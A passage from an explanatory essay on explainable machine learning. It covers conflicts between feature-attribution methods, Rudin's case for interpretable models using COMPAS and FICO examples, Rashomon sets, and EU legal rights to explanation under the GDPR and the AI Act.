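PD(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*, *c*)

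Over the eight cases, the average rises from 0.35 with late payments to 0.5 without them. No applicant would gain this 0.15, because a clean record adds nothing for people with high debt and 0.3 for people with low debt. If only a fifth of applicants had low debt, the average gain would be 0.06, even though the model would be the same.

### Choosing an answer

| Method | Question it answers | What late payments count for | Possible use |
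|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, single changes | Which one fact would change her score? | Nothing | A loan officer checks whether one wrong entry affected her score |
| SHAP, against someone just approved | Why did she score 0.2 less than this person? | −0.15 | The bank answers a complaint that somebody else got a loan |
| Counterfactual | What would get her approved? | One of two things that must change | She decides what to do before applying again |
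| Surrogate rule | Which rule reproduces the decisions? | Everything: nobody with late payments gets a loan | An auditor checks the bank's lending policy |
| Partial dependence | How does a clean record change scores on average? | 0.15 | A developer checks that the model responds in the right direction |

SHAP and partial dependence both give 0.15, but only because of the numbers chosen. The SHAP value depends on the reference person, and partial dependence depends on the mix of applicants.

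An answer that suits one purpose can be harmful for another. Suppose the late payments belong to someone else with the same name. The loan officer who used LIME would correctly find that removing them leaves the score at 0.4, and might leave the file uncorrected. After the applicant had paid off her debt, the lender would then refuse her again because of the error. Wachter and colleagues list three aims that an explanation can serve for the person concerned: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time. A lender legally required to give reasons must also choose among answers like these.

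### Disagreement on real models

Data scientists often see explanations conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

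The interviewees mostly ignored the exact numbers, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of top-*k* features in both explanations) / *k*

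*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and *sign agreement* only if it has the same sign. On the refused loan, single-change LIME and SHAP have the same top two features, job and debt, so their feature agreement is 1. Their rank agreement is 0, because LIME puts the job first and SHAP puts debt first.

LIME and SHAP have a sign agreement of 1/2, because LIME gives debt +0.1 and SHAP gives it −0.25. The measure counts these opposite signs as a disagreement, but they differ only by convention. LIME's number means that low debt raises the score, and SHAP's means that this applicant's high debt lowered hers.

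Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several models and kinds of data. One data set described 1,000 German loan applicants by 20 features each. Another described 4,937 defendants by seven features each. The defendants had been scored by COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The researchers used enough samples for the LIME and SHAP explanations to become stable, so chance variation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because 20 features can be ordered in more ways than seven.

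Part of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different quantities. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output responds to each feature, while gradient × input and integrated gradients estimate how much each feature's value contributed to the output. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between the two pairs, as one would expect if slopes and contributions are different things.

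The researchers also showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. A third of their reasons for choosing which one to rely on concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the aim is to find faults, because an explanation that reveals a surprising fault will look wrong.

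Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work (12 of 14 people) described either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. The other two people proposed using a measure such as fidelity.

### What adding up can't reveal

Even a method used on its own can fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, including Been Kim, 2024) proves this for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. In these methods, the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and if one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs. For moderately rich kinds of model, such as neural networks, a user who relies on these methods to work out how the model behaves can fail to do better than random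 guessing.

Suppose, for example, that a model uses only income. The reference person earns £30,000 and scores 0.3, and the applicant earns £40,000 and scores 0.5. Income is the only feature, so its contribution must be +0.2. But the score might still be rising at £40,000, or it might have peaked at £38,000 and be falling. The contribution is +0.2 either way, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

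The theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously and models flexible enough to bend like this, so it doesn't apply directly to three yes-or-no facts. It also shows only that the methods can fail. But the loan example has a similar gap, since the applicant can't tell from the −0.15 for late payments that a clean record alone would gain them nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. A bank that wants to know whether a clean record would help can change that entry and read the new score. For a model with 20 yes-or-no facts, trying every change of one or two facts takes 210 queries, which a computer can do almost instantly. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test, and a refused applicant usually can't query the bank's model.

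*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary feature attribution can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributing to groups of features can succeed. In the loan example, the order of changes matters only between debt and payment record. Treated as one group, they account for 0.4 of the applicant's shortfall against the approved person, whatever the order, and her job adds 0.2. Grouping them doesn't show how much of the 0.4 is due to late payments, but it may be more faithful to this model, because any split would depend on the order.

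### Living with disagreement or reducing it

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. When two methods differ, they think it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct, because each defines importance in its own way. They want researchers to report the choices behind an explanation, such as the reference, and provide a ten-item checklist. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, similarly finds that changing the baseline can reveal different aspects of what a model has learned and help answer different scientific questions.

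This defence works well for the refused loan, where each number is correct once its question is stated. It works less well for the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied, many of whom picked a method by habit. Someone who hasn't decided on a question can't use the checklist to choose a method. They can only use it afterwards to find out which question their method answered.

Hiding the features that an explanation marks as important can't always show whether the explanation is faithful either, because the tester has to choose what replaces them. If the tester gives our applicant a clean record and changes nothing else, her score stays at 0.4, which favours LIME's answer of 0, but if the tester lowers her debt first, the clean record adds 0.3.

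*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and how they treat interactions between features. It then looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. For the loan model, dividing people by debt produces two such regions. Every method values a clean record at 0 for people with high debt and at 0.3 for people with low debt. Our applicant has high debt, so her clean record is worth 0. This settles the disagreement about her score but not what she should do, since she can get a loan only by moving to the low-debt group.

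Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, and training for it may make the model's decisions worse. The obvious way to make the methods agree about the loan model is to remove the interaction between debt and payment record. The best linear replacement would then refuse the person with low debt, a clean record and no stable job, whom the original model approves.

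Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none. When two models reach the same decision about a person, an auditor might find sex among the top three features of one model but not of the other.

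The same could happen to the bank. A second formula, 0.2 + 0.6BC, makes the same eight decisions but ignores jobs. Compared with the same approved person, SHAP would give our applicant's debt and late payments −0.3 each and her job 0. Both explanations would be accurate about their own models, so this kind of disagreement doesn't mean the explanation method is wrong. But an explanation of one lender's refusal may be a poor guide to what another lender will do.

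Rankings of correlated features can be unreliable even within one kind of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are closely correlated. In its experiments, two correlated features with equal effects swapped places in SHAP rankings about half the time. A version of SHAP meant to take better account of causes didn't help, although the experiments tested only one software package's approximation of it. A bank that tells a refused applicant the "main reason" for its decision may therefore be choosing at random between two facts that usually go together, such as high debt and late payments.

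*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research showing that people can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

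## Explaining a black box or building a readable model

A bank could avoid conflicting explanations by using a model that people can read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known case for doing so. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who builds readable models.

### Rudin's argument

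The argument concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as loans, bail and medical treatment:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour.
2. If the second model always matched the first, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box.
3. If it doesn't always match, some explanations are wrong, and people can't be sure which.
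4. On many of these problems, a readable model is as accurate as a black box.
5. Organisations should therefore use the readable model.

The first two premises describe surrogate models well. The invented bank in the previous section could discard its formula and use the rule that reproduced all eight of its decisions. But other explanations aren't meant to replace the model. For example, it is exactly true that the bank would have approved the applicant if she had had low debt and no late payments, but the bank couldn't decide other applications from that fact alone.

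Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason. If several changes would reverse a refusal, the applicant needs to hear about the one that is easiest for her. The lender rarely knows whether she would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job, and she may not know herself until she tries.

For the third premise, Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that people can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either. The last inference is hasty, because a hospital might trust a black box for its results in clinical trials even if its explanations are poor.

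Even a correct explanation may reveal little. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture the network used but not how it used it. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example for the fourth premise is COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending. It rates people from 1 to 10 using more than 130 pieces of information. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret, and a defendant named Loomis challenged that secrecy in court.

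Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a short list of rules could do as well. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to correct at least half a percentage point of the cases. Older programs add one rule at a time and never check whether another combination would have been better. CORELS eliminates large groups of lists that can't win, and then proves that no other list it could have built from the same conditions has a lower total. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list:

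- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The researchers trained and tested CORELS on ten splits of the data, which gave lists like this one with slightly different age bands. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting an arrest. The results varied by about two percentage points between splits, so the half-point gap means little.

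This comparison slightly favours CORELS, because researchers trained and tested it on data from the same county, while experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. Rudin also notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so it is a better example of a secret model than of a complex one. Comparing CORELS with complex methods trained on the same records is a fairer test of the fourth premise. Random forests and several other such methods did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

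A readable list may not be accurate enough or fair. These lists were wrong about a third of the people. Like COMPAS, they also wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. CORELS could have used race in its rules but never did. The lists rely on age and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). The rules make this easy to see and debate, but they don't remove the disparity.

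COMPAS also shows how an explanation can cite the wrong feature. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score and found that it doesn't seem to vary linearly with age. Once they allowed for this, COMPAS didn't necessarily depend on race. Their partial reconstruction doesn't rule out a role for race, but it shows that ProPublica's model wasn't enough to establish one.

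Rudin adds two practical problems with COMPAS. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and judges may not realise that they need to consider this separately. Its long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, 73% of forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^130). For a form with nine entries, the figure is 9%. But readability doesn't prevent such errors. Angelino and colleagues report that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

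### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in explainable machine learning. It provided about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, each described by 23 features. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain both their model and its individual predictions.

A team from IBM won first place with only two rules, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rules were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, a difference of about 200 mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

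Rudin and her team won a separate recognition prize with a model that groups the features into ten themes, such as late payments and length of credit history. It computes a small risk score for each theme and combines the ten scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared it with other models on the same data:

| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
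|---|---|---|---|
| The team's ten-theme model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Rules from IBM's method | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| XGBoost, a boosted-tree program | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |

All of these except IBM's method used features that the team had first divided into ranges, such as a credit history under 48 months. This preparation mattered more than most of the differences between models. Without it, logistic regression was only 69.9% accurate.

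The low AUC of IBM's rules shows a drawback of extreme simplicity. Two rules can sort applicants into "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay", but they can't rank the applicants within each group. A lender who sets interest rates by risk would need a more detailed ranking.

Rudin presents the contest as a sign of blind belief in black boxes. She writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but the team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says that FICO asked for "an explainable model", which would allow either a black box explained afterwards or a readable model.

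FICO judged the entries by forward simulation, using data scientists who knew the field. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This method suits a model with two rules very well, but it doesn't test whether the rules help anyone make better loans.

### Other evidence from tabular data

Both examples use *tabular* data, where each row is a person and each column is a meaningful fact. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compares models that predict six types of reoffending over two time spans in Florida and Kentucky. Black boxes weren't significantly better than readable models on any of the twelve problems. The readable models also generally beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. Local training probably explains part of that advantage, since models trained in one state tended to do worse in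 the other.

Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures and manhole fires in New York City from records going back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Engineers who could read the models found errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that comparisons on fixed data don't measure.

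In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that very small models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with unpredictable outcomes. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and reported in 2001 that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators. She warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, and her team could have done the same. But IBM's result, Hoadley's result and the pneumonia project's finding that eight kinds of model performed almost equally well all came from outside her team. Together, these results make the fourth premise convincing for the kinds of tabular data that researchers have tested, though they still need to check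 it for each new problem.

Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would produce more of this evidence. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. She expects companies to resist because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not from a published model made of three rules.

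### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains these results by the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. If *L*(*f*) is a model's error on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest error and θ is the extra error that people will accept, the set is:

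{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + θ }

Suppose the best tree misclassifies 20% of past loan applicants and the bank will accept one percentage point more. The set then contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. If 50 of 1,000 possible trees are in the set, the *Rashomon ratio* is 5%.

A large set makes a readable model more likely for the following reason:

1. Take an accurate complex model whose close neighbours are also accurate enough to be in the set.
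2. Simple models can often approximate complex ones, as a staircase can approximate a smooth slope.
3. If a simple model comes close enough to the complex one, it is in the set too.
4. A larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods, and so more chances of containing a simple model.

The bank's two formulas, which made the same eight decisions, are a small example. Both belong to the same Rashomon set, and the one that ignores jobs is easier to read.

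Noise in the outcomes tends to make the Rashomon set larger. Suppose ten defendants have identical records and six of them are arrested again. The best any model can do from those records alone is to predict an arrest for all ten and be right about six, and a simple model can do that as well as a complex one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise makes complex models fail on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models are good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) identifies another source of large Rashomon sets, a wide gap between the categories a model has to separate.

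Semenova and colleagues examined 52 data sets using decision trees of increasing depth or increasingly complex curves. In all 52, the lowest possible error on the training data fell and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of the class. They suggest running several standard algorithms before searching for a readable model. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set of good models may be large and the search worthwhile.

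This suggests that an accurate, readable model exists but does not guarantee it. The argument fails if no simple model comes close to the complex ones, and even if a readable model exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. Models in the set can also make different decisions about the same person. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But if one model approves an applicant and another refuses them, the outcome depends on which model the experts choose.

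### When readability costs accuracy

Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging trees from his own 1984 program, which didn't search for the best tree as modern programs can. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree with Rudin that complex models aren't always more accurate, but they still expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on problems that need a complex model's flexibility.

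Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by finding the most accurate model at each level of complexity. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. In one example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. Its mean squared error is 0.25. The error rises to about 0.42 for the best model that uses height alone, and to 2.04 for one that uses neither.

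The example also shows that a small model can be puzzling. Older children are heavier, but the two-feature model gives weight a negative coefficient (−0.94), because at a given height a heavier child is likely to be younger. Somebody could do the whole calculation by hand and still wrongly conclude that children lose weight as they grow.

IBM faced a trade-off between accuracy and readability when engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer wanted a small decision tree to predict chip quality. A neural network was accurate, but an ordinary tree was not. IBM used the network to decide which training examples the tree should concentrate on, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then tightened control of some factors the tree identified, and the share of wafers that met specifications rose by 1.3%.

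Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, concede that making a model very small almost always makes it less accurate. But they deny a general trade-off between accuracy and *interpretability*, which they define as meeting whatever constraints help people understand models in a given field. This definition makes their claim harder to refute. If a model with two rules is too inaccurate, a larger one can still count as interpretable, and the definition doesn't specify how large it can get.

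### Images and language

The case for readable models is weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Neural networks have a clear advantage on such data. Rudin attributes this partly to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

For images, her preferred alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training data. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those in its examples of that species. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they aren't post hoc, and these networks are roughly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network learns its own measure of resemblance, so a person can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether it matched their colour, their shape or the background.

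The ten challenges of Rudin, Chen and colleagues show how much of this work was unfinished in 2022:

- **Tabular data:** finding the best small trees and rule lists, finding the best point-based scores, and making additive models simpler.
- **Images and other raw data:** reasoning from similar cases, and training networks so that each unit represents one concept, either with labelled concepts or without them.
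- **Other problems:** drawing complex data in two or three dimensions, building in laws of physics or known causes, describing the Rashomon set, and making readable systems that learn by trial and error.

Researchers have made the most progress on tabular data. According to Rudin, by 2025 programs could find an accurate small decision tree within minutes, even on large data sets, and could list every good tree for some data sets. Researchers have made much less progress on language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, wrote in 2026 that readable models are preferable when feasible, but that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable equivalent. They say post hoc methods are often the only tools available for these models.

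This narrows the conclusion of Rudin's 2018 essay without contradicting its argument. She wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. A hospital can still follow her advice when it predicts deaths from a table of test results, but not when it wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes, because there is no readable model it could use instead.

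### Testing both with the same users

Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests apply to readable models as well as to explanations of black boxes, because a model's type is only a proxy for readability until people have tried to use the model. In her 2018 essay, Rudin supported small models partly by citing research on how few items people can hold in mind at once, but in the 2026 paper, she and her co-authors say researchers should test such proxies for each task.

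The proxy can fail, as it did in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where people who could see a linear model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. A bank choosing between the two approaches could give some loan officers a black box's score, others the same score with an explanation, and others a readable model. It would then compare their decisions on the same applications, including some where the model is wrong.

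A readable model shows people the calculation itself, so it doesn't need the separate test of faithfulness that a post hoc explanation does. Developers can also change a faulty weight directly, as the pneumonia team could with the weight for asthma, whereas someone who found the same fault through a post hoc explanation would still have to work out how to correct the network. A test would show this second advantage only if it included repairs. A bank, for example, could plant a fault in each model and record how many developers find it, how long they take to fix it, and whether the fix causes new errors.

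## What the law requires people to be told about decisions on them

A bank can choose between a readable model and a black box, but the law limits what it may keep from the people it refuses. An explanation can help those people in four ways, and each calls for different information. The applicant in the loan example, who had a stable job, high debt and late payments, would need to know the following:

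| Purpose | What she would need |
|---|---|
| To understand the decision | Which facts about her counted, and roughly how |
| To contest it | Whether those facts are correct, and whether the bank was allowed to use them |
| To do better next time | That she needs both low debt and a clean record, and when old late payments stop counting |
| To let others check for discrimination | Little about her own case, because a regulator has to compare results for many applicants |

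### When the law demands reasons from people

Courts and legislatures were deciding who owes whom an explanation long before computers made decisions. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined when American law makes people explain themselves and whether AI systems could meet the same standard. The group included legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, most of them at Harvard. They found that people usually owe an explanation when three conditions hold:

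- The decision affected somebody else. An investor who loses their own money needn't explain why, but one who loses a client's money may have to.
- Somebody can act on the answer, for example by compensating the victim or deciding better next time.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used a forbidden fact, treated two similar people differently, or had a motive to abuse their position.

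These conditions leave room for the law to vary. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons so that the defendant can challenge them, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. A manufacturer that sells a badly designed product is liable whatever its reasons were. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the decision-maker has to explain. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender are enough.

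The time it takes to explain a decision also matters. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals expect this of new doctors but not of experienced ones.

The law is more consistent about what an explanation has to contain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these doesn't require following the calculations inside a model, just as judges can explain their decisions without describing the activity of their neurons. A tester can vary the inputs and see how the output changes. The group therefore concluded that AI systems can generally give the kinds of explanation legally required of people, and recommended holding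 them to a similar standard for now.

They also proposed that a faithful explanation must correctly predict what the system would do, both in the actual case and in cases close to it. In the loan example, "Refused because of high debt" fails this test because it falsely implies that low debt alone would get the applicant her loan.

Some explanations are harder to get from a machine than from a person. If a lawyer asks a doctor whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis, the doctor can answer, though perhaps not accurately. An AI system can provide such an explanation only if its designers stored the inputs and chose the relevant terms in advance. If age wasn't recorded, nobody can find out which other facts stood in for it. Machines are easier to examine in some ways, because a tester can rerun a decision exactly. Social pressure is also one reason juries are allowed to keep their reasoning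 private, and it doesn't affect machines.

To find out whether race influenced a loan decision, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest changing only the applicant's race and seeing whether the outcome changes. This test can miss racial bias. It would have found none in the health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that algorithm didn't use race at all. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognise that a system can reconstruct race from other data. They conclude that the law must let designers collect such sensitive facts to test for this, and forbid them to use the facts for anything else.

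"Accountability of AI Under the Law" (2017) treats explanation as one remedy among others. Statistics are better where people can fully define a good outcome in advance and can wait for some bad ones to happen. Explanation suits incompletely specified problems, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued earlier that year. Courts also often have to decide who was to blame for one particular decision, which statistics can't settle.

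### The dispute over a right to explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't wait for anyone to suspect an error. It deals with automated decisions in several places:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making when they obtain their data. They must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
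- **Article 15** gives people the same information if they ask for it.
- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to bring in a human, state their view and contest the decision.
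- **Recital 71**, part of the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

Only the recital mentions an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, wrote that the regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the preamble. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 require only a general account of how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decisions about people.

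Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the general account from the particular one. If the loan applicant knows the bank's formula and the three facts about her, she can work out why she scored 0.4. This argument is convincing for a formula with three facts but less so for a large network, because a general description that a person can follow usually won't let them calculate their own result.

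Doshi-Velez's own publications reflect the confusion about what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires. In February 2017, she and Kim took it to create a right to explanation. By November, the group she led with Kortz said it required explanation "only in very limited contexts".

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

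If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA didn't owe the loan applicant the information that Article 15 promises about automated decisions. The lender might owe it to her but generally wouldn't have it, because SCHUFA had given it only the result.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Article 22 therefore prohibits calculating such a score unless one of its exceptions applies. The Court added that the prohibition is general, so people don't have to invoke it individually.

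Whether the ruling applies depends on how strongly a lender draws on the score, which an applicant can't easily see. It might not apply to a bank whose staff often overrule the score. Article 22 also seems a poor fit for medicine, where a doctor may weigh a risk score against an examination and other tests before deciding.

### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute over the right to explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't explain her score.

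The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to act, although the company had told her nothing more. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to decide what she should receive. The expert said the company should give her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also provide scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check its account.

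There was good reason to check the information she had received. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had led the phone company to refuse her a contract for €10 a month. Either the information didn't describe the score the company used, or it described it wrongly.

The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. It derived this right from Article 15, with support from the recital. It said the explanation's main purpose is to enable people to state their view and contest the decision. Selbst and Powles had read the law in a similar way.

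Because of this purpose, the company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", even if its system is complicated, and do so concisely and intelligibly, so that the person understands which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either. For a credit score, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

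The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. A plausible account that doesn't match what the system did, like the sentence about the grebe's long neck and yellow beak, would not be enough. The judgment doesn't discuss explanation methods, so it leaves open how close an approximation has to be.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. This review also helps detect false explanations, since an expert working for the authority can compare the company's account with the real system.

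The bank could probably tell the loan applicant that it would have approved her with low debt and no late payments. That explanation would leave out her job, which the bank also used and which raised her score. If the bank also listed the data it considered, she could spot an error, such as somebody else's late payments, and use her separate right to correct it.

These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, consultants at usd expect agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

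### The AI Act's additional right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a second right to explanation. They can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

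Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even if a person made the final decision. If a loan officer considers an AI score along with other evidence, the decision could fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 would still cover it. The organisation that makes the decision must explain it. That organisation may know little about how its supplier's system works, but it can at least say how it used the score.

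The right under Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. It also includes systems for prioritising emergency patients, but not software that is high-risk because it forms part of a medical device, so many patients will have no claim.

It is not entirely clear when the right takes effect. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

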